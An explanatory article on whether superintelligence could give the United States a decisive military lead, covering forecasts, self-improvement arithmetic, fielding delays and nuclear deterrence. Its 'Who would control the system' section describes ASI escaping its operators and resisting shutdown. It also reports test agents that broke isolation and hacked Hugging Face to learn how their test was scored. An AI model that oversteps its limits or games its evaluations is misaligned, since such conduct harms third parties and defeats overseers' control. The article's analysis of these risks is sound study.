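# Artificial superintelligence and American military power relative to allies and rivals

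## Superintelligence, military power and decisive advantage

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had ASI before its rivals might design weapons, break into computer networks and plan campaigns faster than they could. Some strategists argue that the first state to have it could gain a military lead that no rival could overcome. They usually mean the United States, because American companies build the most capable AI models. Others doubt that the technology is near, that armed forces could adopt it quickly, or that it would help much against an opponent with nuclear weapons.

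### AI, AGI and superintelligence

AI is a broad label for software that does things which otherwise take human thought, from recognising a tank in a photograph to writing a computer program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI slightly more loosely, as human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

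Part of the disagreement is over the standard a system must meet. An author has to choose which people the machine must outperform, which tasks count (including whether physical work does) and how many of them it may still fail. The choice is harder because real systems are much better at some tasks than others. Henry Papadatos, director of the French organisation SaferAI, made a related point in remarks that Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* took from The Guardian. He said the term AGI made sense when systems could play only chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general. For military purposes, which abilities a system has may matter more than whether it is called AGI. A cyber command would want a model that finds software flaws better than any human expert, even if the model could not run a warehouse and so was not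 AGI on most definitions.

Forecasters also use milestones that fall short of full superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world without AI. Their next milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The blogger thezvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss timelines often mean different things, and he calls both of these milestones superintelligence. A defence planner who reads that superintelligence may come in 2027 therefore has to check which milestone is meant, because a system that excels at AI research has not necessarily produced any weapons.

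### Three degrees of advantage

AI can give a state better weapons than its rival in many areas of warfare at once, but the state can still lose. Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that armed forces can use AI across the full range of their operations, whereas nuclear weapons remain largely confined to deterrence, and he expects AI to change warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did. A rival with slower targeting software may still win if it has more missiles, shorter supply lines or a greater willingness to take losses, and in time it can copy what works.

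Subnuclear dominance, a much larger advantage, is superiority in every form of force short of nuclear war, with nuclear deterrence left intact. The leading state could sink the other's fleet, ground its aircraft and shut down its military networks, but it could not stop a nuclear strike from destroying its own cities.

A state that could also remove the threat of nuclear retaliation would approach what the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call a strategic monopoly on power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A decisive military advantage is narrower. It lets a state defeat any rival's forces, including its means of nuclear retaliation, but winning a war does not by itself provide the administrators, police and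 local allies needed to rule other countries.

Second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, keeps subnuclear dominance from becoming a monopoly. States obtain it by hiding weapons on submarines, scattering them on mobile launchers, hardening them in silos, and keeping several channels for the order to fire. Submarines matter most for states that have good ones. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that the deterrent value of submarines depends on their being hard to detect.

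A disarming attack is hard because even a very high success rate against each warhead is likely to leave some intact. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average, four survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 1.8 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 percent against each warhead. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence. One breakthrough that exposed every submarine or silenced the whole chain of command would make the warheads fail together. Whether ASI could deliver such a breakthrough is the main dispute about its effect on nuclear deterrence.

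As long as an enemy can retaliate with nuclear weapons, superior forces can pursue only limited aims. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO, and NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing. A United States with dominance below the nuclear level would be in the Soviet Union's position. It might win a naval battle with China, but the closer it came to overthrowing the government in Beijing, the more reason that government would have to use its nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats protect a state's survival more credibly than its distant interests, so that dominance would still be very valuable in a dispute over shipping, islands or a third country.

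### Turning technology into power

Military power is relative, so an American advance that China matches within weeks may leave the balance where it was. An advance also adds to military power only once armed forces can use it. CNAS centres its analysis on this point, arguing that success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either the United States or China.

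It proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between them:

- Economic growth and productive capacity. A richer state with more productive factories can pay for larger forces and replace its losses.
- The information environment. A state whose systems supply much of the world's news and answers gains influence over what foreigners believe.
- New military capabilities, the most direct route.
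- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
- Downstream political effects, among them damage to social cohesion at home.

The last two can weaken the state that builds AGI first. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expects that systems produced by a loop of self-improvement could easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If they did, no government would hold the advantage.

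Attempts to convert AI capability into military power can also fail for practical reasons. According to CNAS, AGI must carry out specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this will prove unworkable. If a model designed a better torpedo in an afternoon, the navy would still need a production line, test firings, trained crews and money, and an older weapon might do the job for less. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* likewise lists slow or inadequate adoption among the causes of relative military decline.

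Those who expect a short lead in AI to become a long one in weapons reply that a sufficiently capable system would also speed up engineering, testing and planning. That is possible, but it is an inference about systems that do not exist. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or people had not found the right methods. They compared this to early electrification, when factory owners used electricity only as a substitute for centralised mechanical power.

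Private companies own the American models, so a lead held by Anthropic or OpenAI becomes an American military lead only if the company and the government agree on terms, or the government compels the company to cooperate. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024, and observes that the companies hold most of the knowledge of what the models can do.

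### Power over rivals and power over allies

A state has military power over a rival if it can defeat the rival or force it to give way by threatening it. Its power over an ally comes from the ally's dependence on it. An ally may rely on American forces for protection, on American chips and software for its own forces, and on American permission to use the best models. Washington can then win many concessions without making threats, because the ally knows that American support could be reduced.

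Superintelligence could increase this dependence. Segal writes that middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea hope to secure an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain. If models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI learns to improve itself, he thinks these states may never catch up. He adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Governments are already involved in controlling access. In June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of safety and national security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

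American power over rivals and American power over allies need not grow together. An American lead that left China's nuclear deterrent intact might change little in Beijing's most important calculations while making Japan or Germany far more dependent on the United States. That dependence has limits, since allies who distrust the United States can look for another supplier. CNAS advises Washington to offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and to avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' sovereign choices.

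### The American lead in late 2026

American companies make the highest-scoring public AI models. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, also behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Segal's figures from May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI, and China had 15 percent.

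Estimates of how far China trails America in AI depend on the measure used. One method counts the months between an American model reaching a given level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. By this measure Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026 and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap.

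Another method compares scores on a given day, and it has produced much smaller numbers:

- 2.7 percent in March 2026, in Stanford University's AI Index, which declared the gap "effectively closed", as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported;
- 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, in a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis relayed in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026);
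- around 3 percent in October, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a state newspaper's account.

The November scores of 65 and 47 imply a gap of 28 percent, but China did not lose that much ground in seven weeks. The analyses use different tests, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models. A Chinese model can also match American models on some tasks and trail them on others. In June, observers praised Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, while CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

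For military questions, it is more useful to measure the American lead over China in months, because that approximates how long one side alone has an ability. The newest estimates range from six or seven months, a figure Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch, to a possible nine if tighter chip rules and new barriers to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) slow Chinese developers. But these estimates cover only released models, and Anthropic has been using stronger ones internally. Everyone else can also get recent technology despite an American lead, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

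### Forecasts of superintelligence

Expert estimates of when ASI will arrive range from next year to perhaps never. Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier companies think it could come within three to five years if performance keeps rising predictably with scale, though he stresses that it "is not a given". According to a CNAS commentary (2025), no one knows whether even AGI is possible.

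The shortest forecasts became shorter in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Humans still controlled the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show competitors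 how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts before 2028. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about such things.

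These forecasts deserve attention, but their record is unsteady. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which superintelligence appeared in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that by December the group had revised the date to 2034. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4 percent chance to the pace of AI-driven acceleration that its members inferred from METR's findings three months later. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, gave a reason for caution that more benchmark data will not settle. He expects the enormous inertia of the real world to delay any complete transformation of society.

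Even if superintelligence arrives early, the United States might not be the only country to have it. If American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

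## The rapid-lead scenario: from months ahead in AI to years ahead in weapons

American companies are months ahead of Chinese ones in AI. In most weapons programmes a lead of months matters little, because armed forces take years to develop and buy a new aircraft or missile. The rapid-lead scenario describes how a lead of months in AI could become a lead of years, even decades, in weapons. The best-known version is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

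### Aschenbrenner's argument

Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run enormous numbers of them day and night to build better successors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who expect this think a small lead could become permanent. The abilities of human experts currently limit the pace of research. If AI did the research, that limit would disappear, and AI might then ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips. A rival a few months behind would be doing its research with weaker AI, so it could fall further behind.

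Aschenbrenner expects the owner of superintelligence to then make a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. He asks readers to imagine the 20th century at that speed, with an army going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons soon after that.

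In the last step of this scenario, robots take over factory work, the economy grows by tens of percent a year, and the leader builds millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner also thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a fast enough intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before the leader had built much. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow things down, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require anything godlike.

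Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had what he describes as a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his count, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

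These figures are good evidence that better weapons can destroy a large army, but they aren't evidence of how fast a state can get such weapons. The coalition had spent years buying its equipment and training crews to use it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay quoted by Amadori and colleagues that a coalition of democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, and so into an "eternal 1991". He meant the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won, not the year of the Gulf War. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call superintelligence a way to speed up all future military innovation, and write that a country which alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Technology explains only part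 of that conquest. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns that the Aztecs lacked, but they also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox weakened the defenders.

All these comparisons start with a side that already has its advantage in the field. To get there from a lead in AI, four premises must hold:

- AI gains are abrupt, so that a few months separate an ordinary system from an overwhelming one.
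- Ideas become fielded weapons quickly.
- Rivals cannot catch up or copy the technology in the meantime.
- The state controls the system.

People who argue about an AI race often fail to distinguish between such premises. Mateusz, a writer on the forum LessWrong whose work the research group Convergence Analysis supported, separates the claim that some possible AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second.

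### Abrupt or gradual gains

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that gradual gains would probably not give any state a decisive military advantage, however large they eventually became. If AI improved armed forces step by step, as new technologies did during the Industrial Revolution, it would spread across borders and other states could keep rough parity through their own programmes. They also think a leader is unlikely to pull away slowly over many years, because the losing states would see the result coming while they still had time to interfere. On their account, ASI would give a decisive advantage only if it resembled the atomic bomb, a single development that shifts the balance of power at once.

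Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months and that the rival is six months behind. The leader is then twice as capable as the rival this year, next year and ten years from now. The absolute gap between them keeps growing, but the rival always reaches the leader's present level six months later. The leader pulls away only if each improvement also makes the next one arrive faster. (A constant gap could still be decisive if some threshold mattered, for instance if a system just good enough to break into every military network won the war by itself.)

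Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study exactly this condition. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, its strength is the product of three quantities:

1. The return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when research effort grows.
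2. The amount of extra research effort that comes from more capable AI.
3. The amount of extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, the effect fizzles out unless outside inputs keep growing.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Existing studies imply that the effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The product reaches 1 if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the increase has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about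 0.6, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Using that figure in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the paper's estimate of 9 percent. The calibration, which the paper describes as very rough, is better evidence that the loop could reach the threshold than that it is safely below it.

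The companies' own measurements do not settle the matter either. In the system card (a technical disclosure document) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a productivity gain of roughly four times, based on its employees' own estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. Favaro and Clark (2026) found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a model can write a lot of code without producing any new knowledge.

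OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a large change in how the company works, but it measures research input, not output. It could even be evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, but algorithms are not improving faster to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

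METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which is newer and comes from outside the company, strengthens the case that AI is speeding up AI research. It does not show that the process can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* presents a model in which improvements may begin to compound from one generation of AI to the next before any acceleration is visible, and in which rapid progress can also occur without compounding. A government watching benchmark scores could therefore miss compounding that has begun or mistake rapid progress for it.

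Bottlenecks could also make an acceleration short-lived. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments rather than on final training runs. A company with a vast staff of automated researchers might find them all waiting for computers to test their ideas. Some improvements also have low limits. If a piece of software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed.

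The most useful distinction for military purposes in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is between narrow and broad AI capabilities. AI may improve very rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and writing efficient code, while improving much less at other tasks. A state with such AI would probably get better cyberweapons long before it got better submarines, because it can test an intrusion tool on a copy of the target's software in minutes but has to test a submarine at sea.

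### What a 12-month lead is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a lead in AI might become a lead in weapons. One country has ASI 12 months before its rival, and ASI makes its military research 10 times faster, close to the pace in Aschenbrenner's compressed century. During those 12 months, the leader makes 10 years of ordinary progress and the rival makes one, so the leader gains 9 years on its rival.

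Now suppose 30 percent of the work cannot go any faster, however good the AI is. Crews need time to train, for example, and AI cannot shorten a missile's test flight. A project that used to take a year now takes 0.3 years for this fixed part and 0.07 years for the rest. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.7/10), or about 2.7. After 12 months the leader has made 2.7 years of progress instead of 10, and its net lead is about 1.7 years.

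Better AI would hardly improve this result. Even if the remaining 70 percent of the work took no time at all, the leader would be only 2.3 years ahead. The share of work that resists acceleration matters much more:

| Share of work AI cannot speed up | Net lead if the rest runs 10 times faster | Net lead if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | No limit |
| 10 percent | 4.3 years | 9 years |
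| 30 percent | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 50 percent | 0.8 years | 1 year |

The same arithmetic puts the Gulf War comparison in doubt. To gain even 20 years on its rival in 12 months, the leader would have to work 21 times as fast overall, which is impossible if more than about 5 percent of the work cannot be sped up. With a head start of three years, the longest that Aschenbrenner mentions in this comparison, the limit is about 13 percent. If the head start were only seven months, the average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, the lead of 1.7 years would shrink to one year.

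Some evidence that a tenfold speed-up of research is plausible comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI came to outperform people at most tasks. However, the question was about technology in general, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how to build warships.

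The model leaves out several things that could make the lead larger. It keeps the speed-up constant all year, although ASI might continue to improve itself. It also fixes the share of slow work at 30 percent, although better robots and simulations might reduce it. Nobody has measured that share, and it must vary widely between weapons. It could be close to zero for malicious software and well over half for an aircraft carrier. The leader could also run many projects at once and finish the year with more kinds of new weapon, even if none arrived sooner.

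Other omissions, by contrast, make the model overstate the leader's military advantage. It measures progress in technology, not the number of weapons that reach combat units, and it leaves out anything the rival does in response. The lead also stops growing once the rival gets an equally good ASI, so the leader would have to decide fairly quickly what to do with its advantage.

### From designs to fielded forces

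The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even brilliant designs would reach the battlefield quickly. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the think tank RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he imagines an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build factories, organise production and make a thousand small policy decisions. The armed forces would then face thousands more before a commander could use the drones.

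Higher intelligence does not solve all of these problems, because many of them come from conflicts of interest and information that people withhold. A contractor may have good reason to hide its real costs. An air force may fight to protect the piloted aircraft that the drones would replace. Fearon argues that there are hard limits on how well any procedure can combine many people's knowledge and preferences into a single decision, and that these limits would apply to AI too.

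AI could also speed up production by designing factories as well as drones, scheduling deliveries and running the robots on the assembly line. Fearon suggests that AGI's most important military effect may come from making one country's defence industry radically more efficient than anyone else's. But he thinks success would depend more on a country's society and government than on its AI.

The strength of the reply depends partly on politics. Governments at war have often pushed aside procurement rules and told factories what to make, and a president who believed that the country had only 12 months to exploit its lead might do the same. It also depends on time. If robots allowed the leader's economy to grow by 30 percent a year, in line with Aschenbrenner's tens of percent, it would be 30 percent larger after 12 months and almost 14 times as large after ten years, which could well be overwhelming.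 An industrial explosion would therefore add much less to a lead of months than to a lead of many years.

Experience so far is closer to Fearon's view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Their firms were using far weaker systems than ASI, so the survey cannot rule out a faster transformation later, but it shows how long organisations can take to benefit from a technology they already have.

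Aschenbrenner's hacking shortcut would avoid most of these delays, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon writes that an AI could greatly strengthen conventional operations in the short run if it could remove every enemy intrusion from its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting. He does not know whether such a system is realistic. States can also prepare for such attacks by isolating critical networks from the internet and keeping backup communications. Fearon thinks that if both sides could penetrate each other's systems, this might even favor peace slightly, since neither could be sure that a complicated attack would work.

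A cyberattack of this kind would have a lasting result only if the attacker sent in ships, aircraft or troops before the defender's networks recovered. The United States already has those forces in large numbers, so the shortcut is more plausible for it than for a smaller country with equally good AI.

### What a shorter lead could achieve

A lead of one or two years in weapons could still matter a great deal. Fearon points out that early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. The first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might likewise take disputed territory or stop someone else from taking it. He expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. If he is right, an American lead would be more useful for protecting Taiwan than for invading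 anyone, and allies that wanted the same protection would have to get the weapons from the United States.

Even a very large lead may not let a state impose its will. Mateusz gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much more powerful than its opponents but did not achieve its political goals. American forces did overthrow the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003, but they could not control the country afterwards. Supporters of the rapid-lead scenario might answer that armies of robots could police an occupied country without tiring or taking casualties, but that would require the industrial explosion as well as the scientific one. Against China, nuclear deterrence would also be an obstacle.

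### How long rivals would stay behind

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose its lead. He warns that China could build the largest data centres faster than America can, because it added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. He also thinks China could steal the models unless American companies greatly improve their security. If the Chinese government were then willing to take greater risks, it might go through its own intelligence explosion faster and overtake the United States. The argument in *Situational Awareness* for a decisive American lead therefore depends on whether American policy can keep rivals behind.

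Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, but the delays that Fearon describes would also affect the imitator. China might copy an AI model in a day, but it would then have to design, build and learn to use the weapons, as the United States had done. Slow production makes it harder for the leader to pull ahead, but it also protects the advantage the leader gains from weapons already in service.

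A rival can often counter a new weapon without matching it, and at lower cost, for example by moving missile launchers more often, hiding them among decoys or spreading aircraft across more bases. These measures also take time. Fearon accepts that the speed of implementation could matter, and that a defender would do better if it had time to adjust or could use similar AI itself. China would have a strong reason to begin them long before any American ASI was ready, and it might also consider stopping the American project by force or sabotage.

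### Who would control the system

A state has a military advantage only if it can decide how to use it. Suppose an ASI designs a country's weapons, guards its networks and directs its drones, then begins to pursue aims its makers did not intend. The country would still legally own the data centres and drones, but the ASI would control them. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of an international hierarchy, but that an ASI which escaped control might take that place instead.

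A capable system with the wrong goal could have reason to resist its operators even without malice, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the first owner of ASI to dominate the world and people who expect ASI to cause human extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, and mainly disagree about whether the operators would keep control.

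Katzke and Futerman argue that this scenario is a reason not to race. To deliver a decisive advantage, ASI must be able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces, and that ability would make it extremely dangerous if it escaped. It must also improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stop working. Anyone who assumes such rapid progress when estimating the military benefits should therefore also assume it when estimating the dangers, and worry more about losing control. The objection does not prove that control would fail.

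An ASI under human control might still be outside the state's control. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman fear that this would make a coup much easier, so an American lead in ASI could leave a small group of Americans in charge of the country.

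There is already evidence that current AI systems break rules when it helps them succeed at a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers four days later. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate constraints to get reward.

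The incident is evidence about these agents and OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't show what an ASI would want or whether better methods could control it. The agents were far from superintelligent, the company contained them once it knew about the attack, and a model is unusually likely to hack something during a hacking test. Even so, a defence ministry should worry that isolation failed and that the developer learned of the attack after the victim did. A military system that ignored its limits in the same way could attack a target that no commander had approved.

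Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly because of the danger of losing control. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment to work on safety. The pause would reduce its military advantage. In the illustration above, a leader that spent 6 months of its 12-month lead this way would finish about 10 months ahead in weapons instead of 1.7 years. If the lead were only two months, he writes, there would be no margin for safety.

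## The disarming scenario: superintelligence against nuclear deterrence

China and Russia could answer a conventional defeat with nuclear weapons, even if they had fallen far behind in everything else. For an American lead to be decisive against either of them, the United States would have to destroy that country's nuclear forces before they fired, cut them off from the leaders who command them, or shoot down nearly everything they launched. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible, and writes in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a couple of years would let the leading country obliterate a rival's military power without heavy losses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe weapons that might upset the nuclear balance but do not predict that anyone will build them. Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that none of these methods is likely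 to work against a state that takes good care of its forces.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Until 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons were revolutionary mainly because they removed this step. A nuclear-armed country can now lose every battle and still do unbearable damage to the winner.

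Fearon builds on Schelling to explain why conventional strength matters less between nuclear powers. He compares an old-fashioned war to a wrestling match, in which the larger and more skilful side can throw the other even if it cares less about the result. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by taking risks. A state might put its forces on alert, threaten to escalate or, in the extreme, use a few nuclear weapons, and each step makes catastrophe more likely for both sides. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk, so what each side has at stake matters at least as much as the size of its forces.

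His example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Without nuclear weapons, such a country would be almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade and has not persuaded Kim Jong Un to give up his weapons programme. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

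The example illustrates the logic but is weaker as evidence for it. North Korea survived for half a century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China and, as Fearon notes, Seoul is within range of its conventional missiles. Its nuclear weapons add the ability to threaten the United States directly.

If a nuclear crisis is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, even the economic boom that Aschenbrenner expects would not enable a country to overthrow a nuclear-armed government. A country 14 times as rich as its rival could build 14 times as many tanks, but the rival could still accept as much risk as before. If a country could take away its rival's nuclear weapons, however, military strength would decide the outcome again.

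### Locating submarines and mobile launchers

Russia and China rely partly on submarines and road-mobile launchers, which an attacker would first have to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate the launchers and even today's quietest submarines. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country unnoticed, finding its nuclear weapons and sabotaging them. Hendrycks and colleagues write of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide.

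Some people who don't discuss superintelligence have similar fears. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) cites several, including the former American arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, who wrote in 2021 that ubiquitous sensors and large-scale data analysis were making retaliatory forces vulnerable. A submarine, for example, leaves faint traces such as a wake and small changes in water temperature. Data from one sensor might not be enough to distinguish these from the ordinary movement of the sea, but AI might be able to do so by combining data from thousands of sensors.

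Fearon replies that the attacker would have to find all the submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons, and destroy them at nearly the same moment. The defender can make this harder in many ways, such as building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and moving launchers at random. If an officer tosses a coin to decide which road a launcher takes, even an ASI cannot know the route in advance. A country that feared its missile submarines were becoming easier to find at sea could keep them in a large lake, out of reach of an enemy navy. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim, who suggested Lakes Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

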